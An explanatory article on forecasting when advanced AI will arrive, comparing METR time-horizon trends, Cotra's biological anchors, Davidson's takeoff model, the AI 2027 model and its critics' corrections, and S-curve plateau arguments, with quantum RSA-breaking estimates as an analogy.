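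Another option is to require a system to match people's success rate at each task length, as the estimate of 444 billion minutes did. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* also does this and finds much steeper growth than METR's 50% horizons show. People also fail more often on long tasks, so the standard gets easier as tasks get longer.

The forecaster must also define what counts as a success. A review of the study by Kwa and colleagues cites METR's later finding that software maintainers would reject about half of the AI-written changes that pass automated tests on SWE-bench. If that held for every task length, a 50% success rate on the tests would mean about 25% by the maintainers' standard, and even a model that passed every test could not reach 80% by that standard.

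### Which tasks the goal includes

An AI's ability to check its own work may matter even more than the length of the task. *Where's my ten minute AGI* notes that AI could already quickly find information in texts that would take most people days to read, yet nobody would say this met a goal of automating days of office work.

In a 2026 post for Redwood Research, Greenblatt makes the distinction for software. If a task is easy and cheap to check, an AI can write tests, run them and keep fixing what fails, so one bad decision rarely ruins the result. He guessed that by March 2026 publicly available models had a 50% horizon of between a month and several years on such tasks that needed no new ideas. For the end of the year he expected a horizon of years to decades at 50% success, but only hours or days at 90%.

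Greenblatt based this partly on his own trials. On two software projects that would take people 3 to 30 years, AI completed what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work, though the code was poor. On an AI research task where further progress depended on good ideas, it made between a few days' and a little over a week's worth of progress. Greenblatt thinks relatively little of today's AI research consists of easily checked work, so the longer horizons are weaker evidence about automating AI research than they seem.

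He put the figure for easily checked tasks at about 20 times METR's, and the figure for typical tasks inside AI companies at a half to a third of METR's. The two figures therefore differ by a factor of 40 to 60, which is 19 to 21 months of growth at a doubling time of 3.6 months. METR's figure in November was 40 hours, so a ratio of 20 would give 800 hours of easily checked work, or about five months of full-time work. That is less than the years he predicted, but he considered a ratio well over 100 plausible, which would give two years or more.

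Greenblatt also gives separate dates for separate goals. He uses Ajeya Cotra's term "parity" for the point where an organisation would do better to dismiss everyone working in a field than to go back to the AI of 2020. His median is early 2031 for parity in AI research and late 2034 for parity in everything needed to build AI and win wars, including mining, manufacturing and construction. Cotra's medians are early 2030 for AI research and mid-2032 for a version of the second goal that leaves out war.

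The gap between the median dates for two milestones is a poor guide to how long it will take to get from one to the other. Greenblatt's median for AI that beats top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks is about 3.5 years after his median for parity in AI research. But if parity arrives before 2035, he expects AI to take only about 1.75 years to get from there to beating top experts.

For example, suppose each of two consecutive steps has a 60% chance of taking one year and a 40% chance of taking ten, independently of the other. The median for each step is one year. But there is only a 36% chance that both take one year, so the median for finishing both is 11 years. Subtracting the first step's median from the median for both gives ten years for the second step, which will probably take one.

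### What a three-year horizon would mean

METR doubts that horizons of months or years have a clear meaning. In a January note, a lead researcher at METR asked what a three-year horizon would imply. It could mean that the AI can replace a person on a three-year project with the usual feedback from a manager, or that it can do the whole job alone. METR could not use its data to choose between these meanings because its suite had no tasks that involved interacting with a person.

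The two readings could give dates that are years apart. If a manager checks the work every week and catches every serious mistake, the AI only has to work well for about 40 hours at a time. If it works alone, it has to work well for 6,000 hours. The difference is 7.2 doublings, or 26 months at a doubling time of 3.6 months. This is an extreme case because managers miss some mistakes, but most projects lasting months involve other people.

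Even a well-defined horizon would not measure how much human work remains. The METR researcher pointed out that an AI that needs help half as often may fail in more complicated ways, so each failure takes longer to fix.

Partly because of these doubts, Thomas Kwa of METR built a model whose goal is 99% automation of AI research and development. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) does not use time horizons. It assumes that the automated share of the work follows an S-shaped curve as effective compute grows. Effective compute is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of AI software.

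The exact percentage still matters a lot. In Kwa's model, human work is the bottleneck, so 90% automation makes researchers ten times as productive and 99% makes them 100 times as productive. Going from 90% to 99% would take about 2.7 years if effective compute kept growing 13-fold a year, as he assumes for early 2026, and led to automation at a mid-range rate. It takes less time in the full model, where automation speeds up research. This goal has the advantage that researchers can estimate today's automated share by measuring how much AI speeds up their work, though Kwa's own starting estimate ranges from 25% to 50%.

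### Definitions of AGI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) roughly means AI that can do almost everything people can. The AI Futures Project mostly avoids the term and forecasts narrower goals. Its nearest equivalent is AI at least as good as top human experts at "virtually all cognitive tasks". One reader called that useless without a definition of "virtually", since the last few percent could be the hardest. In the December model, AI meets this standard if it could fully automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States after three months of preparation. Greenblatt worried that this was weaker than the forecasters intended, so his version also requires the AI to beat human experts in every reasonably important field of research that people can do remotely.

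Published dates for AGI differ by far more than such details would suggest. AI Futures Project cites a 2023 survey of AI academics in which the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every possible task without help, but 2116 for when every human occupation could be fully automated. Occupations are made up of tasks, so machines that met the first definition should be able to meet the second almost immediately. The difference between the definitions can therefore explain very little of the 69-year gap. Answers also changed greatly depending on whether respondents were estimating the probability of reaching a goal by a given year or the year that matched a given probability, which suggests that many had no settled forecast.

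By late 2025, a combined estimate from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2030. That is 17 years before the earlier of the survey's medians, but we cannot attribute the gap to definitions alone, because different people made these forecasts two years later, in answer to different questions.

Comparing one forecaster's dates for different goals is a better guide to how much definitions matter. Cotra's two medians are about two and a half years apart and Greenblatt's nearly four, even though their second goals add most of heavy industry. So among people who expect fast progress, definitions can explain differences of a few years but not of decades. Definitions matter more to people who expect slow progress, because if capability doubles only every two years, raising a goal tenfold delays the forecast date by almost seven years instead of one.

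## Goals defined by computing resources

Before METR began measuring time horizons, the best-known AI forecasts defined the goal as an amount of computation. The forecaster estimated how many calculations it would take to train an AI with the desired ability, then worked out when a company could afford that many. The unit is the *FLOP*, or floating-point operation, a single arithmetic step such as adding or multiplying two numbers. OpenAI used about 10²³ FLOP to train GPT-3, the most advanced AI of 2020.

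The starting value is fairly certain because engineers can count operations and have long records of what each one costs. But nobody knows how many operations human-level ability requires, so the goal is uncertain.

### Cotra's biological anchors

In 2020 the foundation Open Philanthropy asked Ajeya Cotra, one of its senior researchers, when human-level AI would arrive. The answer mattered because the foundation probably controlled most of the money in AI safety, according to *Biological Anchors*, a review of her report. Cotra forecast *transformative AI*, AI that would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She asked how much computation it would take to train such an AI with 2020 algorithms.

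She treated the human brain as proof that general intelligence is possible and looked for the amount of computation that had "trained" it. There are several ways to count this, and she called her six answers *biological anchors*:

- The lifetime anchor counts the computation a brain performs from birth to age 32.
- The evolution anchor counts the computation in all nervous systems since the first neurons. Cotra assumed about 10²¹ ancestors alive at any time, each computing about as much as a nematode worm.
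- Three neural-network anchors assume an AI that computes about as fast as a brain and has as many adjustable parameters as is normal for a network of that speed.
- The genome anchor assumes the same speed but only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes.

The neural-network anchors differ in *effective horizon length*, the amount of data needed to tell whether a change to the AI has made it better or worse. Cotra measured this as the time a person would need to take in that data. It ranges from one second to 1,000 seconds for the short anchor and from a million to a billion seconds for the long one.

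The medians and weights below come from a 2022 summary by Epoch AI. Each date is the approximate forecast if one anchor gets all the weight.

| Anchor | Median requirement (FLOP) | Weight | Date if used alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10²⁸ | 5% | 2027 |
| Neural network, short horizon | 10³² | 15% | 2037 |
| Genome | 10³³ | 10% | 2040 |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% | 2045 |
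| Neural network, long horizon | 10³⁷ | 20% | 2055 |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% | 2071 |

Cotra reserved the remaining 10% for the possibility that every anchor was far too low.

The dates also depend on starting values and growth rates. Cotra estimated that a dollar bought about 10¹⁷ operations in 2020 and that a company would spend $1 billion on a single training run by 2025. She expected the price of computation to halve every two and a half years and spending to double every two years until it reached 1% of the largest economy's output. She also expected better algorithms to halve the computation required every two to three years. Her median date for transformative AI, with all the anchors weighted together, was 2052, which she rounded to 2050. She gave a 10% chance that it would arrive by 2031 and about a 78% chance by 2100.

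The single-anchor dates come from a simplified version of this model. It assumes that algorithms double in efficiency every two and a half years and that spending growth slows to 3% a year once spending reaches $200 billion, and it omits Cotra's eventual ceilings on progress. Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, lists the full model's dates for requirements of 10³³, 10³⁶ and 10³⁹ FLOP as 2043, 2050 and 2062, which are close to the simplified version's 2040, 2051 and 2063.

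Part of the spread comes from uncertainty about the brain. Joe Carlsmith, also of Open Philanthropy, estimated in 2020 that matching the brain's abilities would probably take between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ operations a second. Thirty-two years is about a billion seconds, so a lifetime of brain activity comes to between 10²² and 10²⁶ operations. Training GPT-3 took more operations than the bottom of that range but produced nothing transformative. Cotra's median for the lifetime anchor is much higher, partly because human designs are usually less efficient than nature's.

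For the neural-network anchors, a higher estimate of the brain's computing speed implies a larger network, which also needs more training data. If data needs rise nearly in proportion to the network's size, Carlsmith's range of four orders of magnitude for the brain's speed becomes a range of seven or eight for the training requirement. Effective horizon length can add as many as nine more orders of magnitude, and Cotra named it as her largest source of uncertainty.

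### Whether the anchor decides the answer

A model that gives 2027 with one anchor and 2071 with another can look like an elaborate way of stating the forecaster's opinion. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, rejected the method as fundamentally flawed because he did not trust the anchors and expected new kinds of AI to make the calculation irrelevant. He argued that if existing methods would take until the 2050s, researchers would probably find better ones first.

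Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy agreed with most of the specific criticisms he had heard but still found the method useful. In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he defended it as a way to set limits on the date. On this view, the wide spread accurately reflects how little forecasters know. The evolution anchor is useful because it requires so much computation. If companies could afford even 10⁴¹ operations by the 2070s, a forecaster needs a good reason to be confident that transformative AI will not arrive this century. In *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, he added that most of Yudkowsky's critique seemed aimed at assumptions the report did not make.

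The median date also depends on the anchors less than the table suggests, because the high and low ones largely offset each other. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a retrospective from February 2026, points out that keeping only the central anchor barely changes the result. The simplified arithmetic gives a similar result, since replacing the medium-horizon anchor with the middle of Cotra's weighted distribution, roughly 10³⁵ FLOP, delays the date by about two years.

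The retrospective also argues that METR's measurements have ruled out the short-horizon anchor, because AI can already do tasks much longer than a few seconds. But METR measures the length of tasks an AI can complete, whereas Cotra's horizon is about how much data it takes to judge a change during training. An AI could learn from quick feedback and still complete long tasks, so METR's measurements are weaker evidence against the anchor than the retrospective suggests.

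The defence based on ignorance has a larger gap, because Cotra gave the requirement a very wide distribution but used single values for the rates at which prices fell and algorithms improved. Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, warned two years later that this made the model overconfident, and the largest error turned out to be in those rates.

### Turning orders of magnitude into years

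If the computation available for training grows by a factor *g* each year, the time it takes to gain one order of magnitude is

$$\text{years per order of magnitude}=\frac{1}{\log_{10} g}$$

If compute grows fivefold a year, which is near the top of recent estimates, it takes about 1.4 years to grow by an order of magnitude. Better algorithms shorten that time. If they also cut the computation needed for a given result to a third each year, effective compute, which counts both gains, grows 15-fold a year (5 × 3), and an order of magnitude takes about 0.85 years.

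*What Happened With Bio Anchors?* uses this kind of calculation to explain why Cotra's date now looks so late. It says that she and Davidson expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, and that it actually grew 10.7-fold. (Cotra's own doubling times for the years after 2025 imply only about 2.5-fold growth.) Going from GPT-3's 10²³ operations to 10³⁵, an increase of 12 orders of magnitude, takes almost 22 years at 3.6-fold growth and just under 12 at 10.7-fold, which changes the date from about 2042 to 2032. At the slower rate, Cotra would have had to raise the requirement about 350,000-fold to delay the forecast by the same ten years.

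Most of the error came from algorithms. Cotra expected them to improve by about 30% a year, but the retrospective, using Epoch AI's figures, puts the actual improvement at 200%, or threefold. Correcting only that number cuts the 22 years to 13.

Cotra warned that she had spent less time on algorithms than on any other main part of the model. She relied mainly on work by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, who measured how much computation it took to match AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012. By 2019 it took 44 times less, a halving every 16 months. She then assumed slower progress for transformative AI, because researchers could not optimise for it directly as they could for an image test. That adjustment accounts for only about a third of the shortfall on a logarithmic scale. The rest came from the image-recognition result itself, which showed efficiency improving by about 70% a year.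 Later research found that measured progress can differ by an order of magnitude between easy and hard tasks, and matching AlexNet had become an easy one.

Researchers still dispute the rate. Other estimates are about sixfold a year, and Aaron Scher, an AI researcher, has calculated a rate between 16- and 60-fold from how much computation later models needed to match earlier ones. The table combines each estimate with fivefold growth in computation. The last column uses four orders of magnitude, Davidson's best guess for the gap between AI that could do a fifth of the economy's cognitive tasks and AI that could do all of them.

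| Yearly gain from algorithms | Growth in effective compute | Time per order of magnitude | Time for four orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 5-fold | 17 months | 5.7 years |
| 3-fold | 15-fold | 10 months | 3.4 years |
| 6-fold | 30-fold | 8 months | 2.7 years |
| 16-fold | 80-fold | 6 months | 2.1 years |
| 60-fold | 300-fold | 5 months | 1.6 years |

Raising the estimate from threefold to 60-fold roughly halves the forecast time. However, the highest estimates measure how little computing a developer needs to match an existing ability. A small model can learn from a larger model's answers, for example, but no model can provide such answers for an ability that no AI has reached. A forecaster interested in new abilities should therefore be cautious about using the 60-fold figure.

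A faster rate may also leave the date unchanged, depending on how the forecaster set the goal. Suppose someone thinks human-level AI needs two more advances as large as that of the past two years. If algorithmic progress is threefold a year, the past two years multiplied effective compute by 225. If it is 60-fold a year, they multiplied it by 90,000. The goal is further away in the second case, but effective compute also grows faster, so the forecast is four years in both cases. If the goal is instead a fixed number taken from biology, it doesn't change with the rate, so a faster rate brings the date forward.

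### Davidson's takeoff model

In Cotra's model, AI arrives all at once, without help from earlier, less capable systems. Davidson added that help and set a more demanding goal: AI that could readily automate every cognitive task in the economy. He therefore shifted Cotra's distribution of compute requirements up by one order of magnitude, to a median of about 10³⁶ FLOP.

At each step, the model calculates the effective compute in the largest training run:

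$$\text{effective compute}=\text{software}\times\frac{\text{FLOP}}{\$}\times\text{spending}$$

The model converts the result into the share of tasks AI can do. With Davidson's best guesses, 10³² effective FLOP gives AI that can do 20% of tasks, and 10³⁶ gives AI that can do all of them. It then adds AI's work to chip research, algorithm research and the economy as a whole, which raises all three factors for the next step. For instance, if AI takes over half of all tasks, people can concentrate on the other half, so output at least doubles.

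In the best-guess case, this feedback shortens the time between 20% and full automation from about 12 years to about five, and makes full automation arrive earlier. When Davidson ran 10,000 Monte Carlo simulations, each with randomly drawn inputs, the median date for full automation was 2043, ten years earlier than in Cotra's model. A tenth of the simulations reached full automation before 2030, and at least a tenth had not reached it by 2100.

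The feedback also makes the date less sensitive to the goal. Raising the requirement from 10³³ to 10³⁹ FLOP delays AI by 19 years in Cotra's model but by only 12 in Davidson's. Part of the difference arises because Davidson also changed the gap between the requirements for 20% and full automation. For a fixed goal, a wider gap brings full automation sooner, because useful but limited AI appears earlier and has longer to speed up research. In Davidson's second set of simulations, lowering the median requirement from 10³⁶ to 10³¹ FLOP moved the median date from 2043 to 2034, or a little under two years per order of magnitude.

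Davidson also moved each input from a cautious value to an aggressive one, holding the others fixed, to see how much it changed the time from 20% to full automation. The training requirement mattered most, followed by the size of the gap, then the penalty for having many researchers work in parallel, then how much software improves as research effort grows. The arrival date may not depend on the same inputs. Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*, which introduces the online version of the model, calls this a "superficial" sensitivity analysis.

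Kannegieter sent Davidson a review with five arguments for later dates for full automation. But when John Crox updated the model with newer data in 2025, its central date moved from about 2040 to around 2030.

*What Happened With Bio Anchors?* attributes that shift to faster growth, but Crox also lowered the goal, which had a larger effect. Raising the growth in effective compute from about 2.5-fold to 12-fold a year moved the date to late 2034. Lowering the goal from 10³⁶ to 2 × 10³² FLOP, without the faster growth, moved it to 2032. With both changes, the model gave late 2028, which Crox summarised more cautiously as around 2030.

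Crox derived the new goal from a starting value. He judged that the AI of late 2024 could automate about 2.5% of the tasks in AI research, and he estimated that companies had trained it with about 10²⁷ effective FLOP. Davidson's model puts about six orders of magnitude between 1% and full automation, which let Crox calculate how much more effective FLOP full automation would require. If the AI of late 2024 could actually automate only 1% of the tasks, the requirement rises to about 5 × 10³² FLOP, which delays the forecast by only four or five months at his growth rate. If the distance from 1% to full automation is eight orders of magnitude, as he assumed in his conservative scenario, the extra two add almost two years. That distance is still a guess, and AI's progress up to 2.5% can't show how hard the remaining tasks will be to automate.

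### A goal that engineers can revise

Quantum computing has a goal of the same type, supported by much better evidence. RSA-2048, a widely used form of encryption, is secure because ordinary computers cannot find the prime factors of a 2,048-bit number in any reasonable time. A large enough quantum computer could find them. Its basic units, *qubits*, make frequent errors, so it would need a great many qubits to detect and correct them.

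In 2019 Craig Gidney and Martin Ekerå calculated that a machine with 20 million qubits could break RSA-2048 in eight hours. In 2025 Gidney lowered the estimate to under one million qubits, running for less than a week. He assumed the same error rate, one in a thousand operations. The reduction came from more efficient arithmetic and more compact ways to store and prepare the qubits. In February 2026, researchers at the company Iceberg Quantum proposed a design with fewer than 100,000 qubits, based on an error-correcting code that packs information more densely but needs more complicated connections between qubits.

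Each of these revisions brings the date forward without any improvement in hardware, because a lower requirement takes fewer doublings to reach. Suppose the best machine has 1,000 qubits of the quality these designs assume, and the number doubles every two years. Reaching 20 million qubits takes 14.3 doublings, or almost 29 years. Reaching one million takes about 20 years, and reaching 100,000 takes about 13.

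If the requirement keeps falling, a forecaster can include the decline in the growth rate:

$$T=\frac{\log(G/S)}{\log g+\log r}$$

Here *S* is the number of qubits available today, *G* is the number required today, *g* is the yearly growth in qubits and *r* is the factor by which the requirement falls each year. Effective compute accounts for algorithmic progress in the same way. The requirement fell from 20 million qubits to one million in six years, an average factor of about 1.65 a year. If that rate continued, the 20-year forecast for one million qubits would shrink to about eight years. But the requirement fell because a few people had particular ideas, and such ideas may not keep coming at the same rate. Forecasters should also take *G* and *S* from the same date, because anyone who starts from the 2025 requirement and also applies the decline since 2019 counts the same savings twice.

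Each quantum estimate describes a specific design, so other engineers can check the arithmetic and see which assumption reduced the number of qubits. If the design is sound and the hardware performed as assumed, that number would be enough, so better designs can only lower the requirement. Cotra's anchors do not set an upper limit in this way. The brain shows that general intelligence is possible, but not that 10³⁵ operations would be enough to train it in a machine, and new evidence could move that figure up or down.

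## When the shape of the curve matters more than its endpoints

Under steady growth, doubling or halving the starting value or the goal always shifts the forecast date by one doubling time. If each doubling takes less time than the one before, the same change shifts the date by less and less, and the assumed shape of the curve can determine the date almost by itself, as it did in the time-horizon model that Lifland and Jurkovic built for *AI 2027*.

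### How the *AI 2027* model works

The model repeats one calculation many times with different inputs to produce a distribution of dates. Every run starts from the same 15-minute horizon, then samples the horizon a superhuman coder would need and the current doubling time, which has a median of 4.5 months and an 80% interval of 2.5 to 9 months.

Next, the run selects the shape of the curve. In 45% of Lifland's runs, each doubling takes 10% less time than the last. In another 10% of runs, each doubling takes 10% more time, and in the rest the doubling time stays constant. The run then adds some months for making the AI cheap and fast enough, which gives the total time needed at 2024's pace of research.

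Finally, the model shortens that time because AI helps with the research. If *p* is the progress made so far and *P* is the total required, the speed of algorithm research relative to research without AI is

$$v(p)=m_0\left(\frac{m_1}{m_0}\right)^{p/P}$$

Here *m*₀ is the current speed-up, about 1.1, and *m*₁ is the speed-up once a superhuman coder exists, 8.5 in Lifland's median estimate. The model averages *v* with 1 to reflect the assumption that AI does not speed up the growth of computing power. It moves forward one day at a time until *p* reaches *P*.

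These speed-ups make the forecast date much earlier. Sixteen steady doublings of 4.5 months each would take until 2031. With Lifland's median inputs, the full model reaches the superhuman coder in September 2028 if growth is steady and in January 2027 if it is superexponential, according to AI Futures Project.

### A limit on the waiting time

The superexponential runs have an unusual property, which is easiest to see without the speed-ups. Let the first doubling take *T*₀ and each later one be a fraction *α* shorter than the last. The second doubling takes (1 − *α*)*T*₀, the third (1 − *α*)²*T*₀, and so on. This is a geometric series, so *n* doublings take

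$$T_n=T_0\,\frac{1-(1-\alpha)^n}{\alpha}$$

As *n* grows, (1 − *α*)ⁿ shrinks towards zero, so the total never exceeds *T*₀/*α*. With *T*₀ at 4.5 months and *α* at 0.1, the limit is 45 months. At that point the horizon becomes infinite, whatever its starting value. The table shows how long it takes to reach Lifland's median goal of ten working years, or 20,000 hours.

| Starting value | Doublings | Steady doubling | Each doubling 10% shorter |
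|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 16.3 | 73.3 months | 36.9 months |
| 1 minute | 20.2 | 90.9 months | 39.6 months |
| 15 nanoseconds | 52.1 | 234 months | 44.8 months |

Starting at one minute instead of 15 adds 17.6 months to the forecast under steady doubling, but only 2.7 months if each doubling takes less time than the last. In the second case, the extra doublings come at the end, when each takes less than a month.

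The date now depends mostly on *T*₀ and *α*. From a 15-minute starting horizon, reaching the goal takes 51 months if *α* is 5% and 28 months if it is 15%. Titotal pointed out that the first version of the model fixed *α* at 10% in every superexponential run. Lifland added uncertainty about *α* only in a later version. Titotal also rearranged the formula to give the horizon at a chosen date. For 2030, the result was a complex number, because the curve reaches infinity before then.

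Peter Johnson, a reader who ran the published code, tested the full model with a starting value of 15 nanoseconds, 60 billion times lower than the real one. The median date for a superhuman coder was still 2035. In nearly half the runs, growth was superexponential, so the doublings had to finish within about 25 to 90 months, depending on *T*₀. In most of the others, steady growth would have added more than 13 years, but the speed-ups shortened that delay.

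Lifland first replied that 2027 and 2035 were very different results. He then accepted that the model behaved unreasonably when the starting value was very low. If AI's horizon had really been that short, he would have thought rapid superexponential growth much less likely.

In a longer reply to critics in late 2025, the forecasters proposed that anyone who lowers the starting value should also lengthen the first doubling, because an AI with a shorter horizon is at an earlier point on the curve, where doublings are slower. If the doubling time is 4.5 months at a 15-minute horizon, it should be about 6.8 months at one minute. The lower start then adds 23 months to the forecast, more than it would under steady growth.

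This remedy makes sense if AI is less capable than forecasters thought, but it does not help with a measurement error that affects all models equally. If METR had overstated every horizon 15-fold, the measured doubling time would still be 4.5 months, and with the same *α* the correction would still delay the goal by only 2.7 months. Readers who accept this curve therefore have little reason to worry about such errors, and those who doubt it can examine the evidence for *α*.

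### The case for ever-faster doublings

The forecasters' main argument starts with an AI that is better than people at coding tasks of every length. Task length is measured by how long people take to finish, so such an AI might succeed more than 80% of the time at any length, which would make its 80% horizon infinite. If companies can build this AI with a finite amount of effective compute, the horizon must become infinite at a finite point, which is impossible under steady doubling.

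One reader of AI Futures Project's blog objected that any finite system has a finite horizon, even if that horizon grows past 10,000 years. The project agreed that exponential growth is generally much more common but defended an exception for METR's trend. Titotal objected that people could achieve a great deal with unlimited time, so success at tasks of every length is an extraordinary standard. In the original forecast, the authors had also doubted whether horizons would ever become infinite, since success rates might keep falling as tasks get longer.

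Even if the argument is right, it only shows that growth must speed up at some point before AI surpasses people on tasks of every length. The *AI 2027* model needs the acceleration to begin at a task length of 15 minutes. The forecasters admit that growth could stay close to exponential until near the end, though they consider such a sudden change unlikely. The argument also gives no reason to choose 10% over 3%.

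In his second argument, Lifland suggests that going from one-minute to two-minute tasks mostly takes specialised knowledge, while very long tasks depend more on planning, dividing up work and noticing mistakes. Those skills carry over from one long task to another, so each doubling should be easier than the last. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, going from one-month to two-month tasks takes about 60% as long as going from one-day to two-day tasks.

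Titotal expected the opposite for current AI, which learns from huge numbers of examples. The internet has many more tutorials for short tasks than for long ones. An amateur can often finish a week's work by following a tutorial, but a year-long project needs experience. Both intuitions are plausible, but neither side measured the difficulty of successive doublings.

Lifland also concluded that the model's curve was too aggressive at short horizons compared with long ones, because he expected substantial acceleration to begin when horizons reach weeks or months. If each doubling takes 4.5 months until the horizon reaches one month, and each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, reaching the ten-year goal takes 65 months. It takes 37 months if doublings shorten from the start and 73 months if they never shorten.

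The original forecast also cited the recent speed-up in METR's trend. Titotal answered that this would fit a one-off burst or a new, faster exponential just as well. Johnson objected that the model already assumed AI was speeding up research. If so, the research speed-up could explain the faster trend, and using that trend to justify shorter doublings would count the research speed-up twice.

Lifland replied that the two effects are separate, because doublings could get easier even without AI's help. That is true, but one observation still isn't strong evidence for both. The forecasters have since said that the speed-up is weak evidence and that they rely on the conceptual arguments. In AI Futures Project's December 2025 post, Kokotajlo leaned against interpreting the speed-up as superexponential, because progress on other benchmarks had also sped up and the growth of reinforcement learning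 was another possible explanation.

Lifland agreed to remove the forecasters' fourth argument for superexponential growth, which was that companies were releasing models sooner after training them. The delay was about one month for Grok 3, compared with a rumoured seven months for GPT-4. The argument was wrong because if older models were finished long before their release, the true gaps between models were longer than the release dates suggest, so growth was slower.

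### What the critics changed

Titotal also ran the model backwards and found that it put the speed of research in 2022 at about 0.6 times what it would have been without AI. Jurkovic's own estimate was that AI had made algorithmic progress 3 to 30% faster between 2022 and 2024. A bug caused the low 2022 figure. Lifland had meant to apply the speed-up formula only to the part of the multiplier above 1, but the code applied it to the whole multiplier. As a result, algorithm research halfway to the goal ran 3.06 times as fast as without AI, instead of the intended 1.87.

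Fixing this delayed the median by nine months. This fix, changes prompted by Johnson, and some smaller changes of the forecasters' own together moved Lifland's median from August 2027 to November 2029. The probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. The forecasters paid titotal and Johnson $500 each and maintained that the model had still been worth publishing.

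After the correction, the superexponential curve fit past horizons better and the steady curve fit them worse. The forecasters called this partly luck, since they had not tested the fit before publication. The steady curve's poor fit comes mainly from the three earliest models, and the forecasters give models of that age less weight because METR measured them on a different kind of task.

Titotal also discovered that the curve in the chart that made the forecast famous did not come from the model. The chart's caption described doublings that got 15% easier each time, while the model used 10%. The forecasters apologised and later found that the chart's code had applied the 15% to each doubling of the horizon's logarithm. They also argued that the mistake had understated their case. The model's central run had lower horizons in 2025 than the chart did, so the strong results that followed would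 have looked like better support for the model.

Titotal's broadest objection was that METR's data cannot support such a complicated model. To show this, titotal fitted two superexponential curves to the 11 horizons in METR's first study. Each curve had three parameters, while the full model had at least nine. The two curves fitted the data almost equally well, but one predicted an infinite horizon by 2030 and the other a horizon of a few months.

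The forecasters agreed that many curves fit the data, but replied that leaving out an important influence only means adjusting for it by intuition afterwards, and that a model at least makes the guesses visible. That is a good reason to publish a model, but it doesn't support any particular value of *α*. The forecasters still concluded that they should have given superexponential growth more than 45% of the weight.

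### One parameter in the later model

The AI Futures Model of December 2025 keeps the same idea but measures doublings against effective compute instead of time. Each doubling of the horizon takes *d* times as many orders of magnitude of effective compute as the one before. The forecasters call *d* the doubling-difficulty growth factor. It corresponds to 1 − *α*, so growth is steady when *d* is 1 and doublings get harder when it is above 1. Their median estimate was 0.92.

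Thomas Kwa reports in METR's research note on his simpler model that this one parameter could move the forecast for the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. Responding to the same criticism, Kokotajlo said that the range has no real upper end, because the model also accepts values above 1.

The effect of *d* depends on how distant the goal is. METR put the 80% horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 42 minutes, which is 18.4 doublings short of Lifland's requirement of 125 working years. Those doublings take 18.4 times as much progress, in orders of magnitude, as the first one alone if *d* is 1, but only 9.8 times as much if *d* is 0.92. For Kokotajlo's original three-year requirement, the figures are 13.1 and 8.3. The model also assumes that growth in computing power and staff will slow, so the additional orders of magnitude come when each one takes longest.

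With Kokotajlo's settings, switching to steady growth delayed the forecast arrival of the Automated Coder by five years, to 2034. The forecast was 2030 if he also used the recent doubling time of about four months. He doubted that he should hold his other settings fixed, because his estimate of the necessary horizon had assumed a superexponential curve.

In the *AI 2027* model, the same switch added only 20 months. One likely reason is that AI helps much less in the new model before coding is fully automated, so it no longer shortens a long series of doublings as much. The new model's date for a superhuman coder is five years later than the old one's, and AI's smaller contribution accounts for about two of those years. Updated parameters, slower growth in computing power and staff, and the need for computing power to run experiments added about a year each.

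Kwa thinks time horizons are too poorly defined to estimate *d* precisely. His own model doesn't use them, assumes no superexponential growth, and has eight parameters instead of 33. Its median date for 99% automation is 2032. That date depends most on how quickly software improvements get harder to find and how much more efficient AI must become to automate a larger share of the work. Kwa found that the date passes 2036 only if both inputs are near the unfavourable end of his ranges.

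This narrower range is not strong evidence that the date is well known. Kwa cannot easily test the model on past data, because AI automated very little research before 2025. He also excludes the case in which progress "hits a wall", where growth in computing power and staff slows around 2030 and there are no new breakthroughs. So the model is less sensitive to curves that bend upward, but it still depends on the curve not flattening.

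### Curves that flatten

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) argue in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* that the flattening may already have started. They fitted an S-shaped curve to the horizons of the 15 leading models in METR's data, ending with OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max of November 2025. Growth on such a curve is fastest at its inflection point, halfway to the ceiling. Their fit put that point at 6 June 2025.

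They also built a second model, in which a horizon is the product of a model's basic ability and a boost from reasoning:

$$h=\gamma_1\,b(t)\,\big(1+\gamma_2\,r(t)\big)$$

Both *b* and *r* follow S-shaped curves. In the fitted model, basic ability passed its inflection point in November 2024, and reasoning was projected to do so in June 2026. The forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then levels off. The paper also proves that a product of several S-shaped curves, each starting later than the last, keeps growing rapidly until the final one flattens. On this view, growth has looked exponential because new breakthroughs arrived in time, and that growth will continue only if more arrive.

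The main weakness is how Ge and colleagues measured fit. METR fits its trend to the logarithm of the horizon, so being wrong by a factor of two counts equally for every model. Ge and colleagues fit their simple S-curve by minimising squared errors in minutes. An error of 20 minutes on a two-hour horizon then counts 3,600 times as much as an error of 20 seconds on a very early model, so the last few models largely determine the curve's shape. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that this makes their comparison with METR's exponential unfair. They also note that they tested the curves on the same data they used to fit them, and that their model has more parameters. They present a plateau as a plausible alternative but don't claim to have shown that one is coming.

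Later results count against the simple S-curve. Such a curve reaches half its ceiling at the inflection point. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes two months after that point, so the implied ceiling is at most about four and a half hours. On METR's newer suite, where GPT-5 scored 55% higher, the ceiling is at most about seven hours. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in the month the paper came out. In the second model, growth plateaus from mid-2026, but METR's November results show no sign of a plateau so far.

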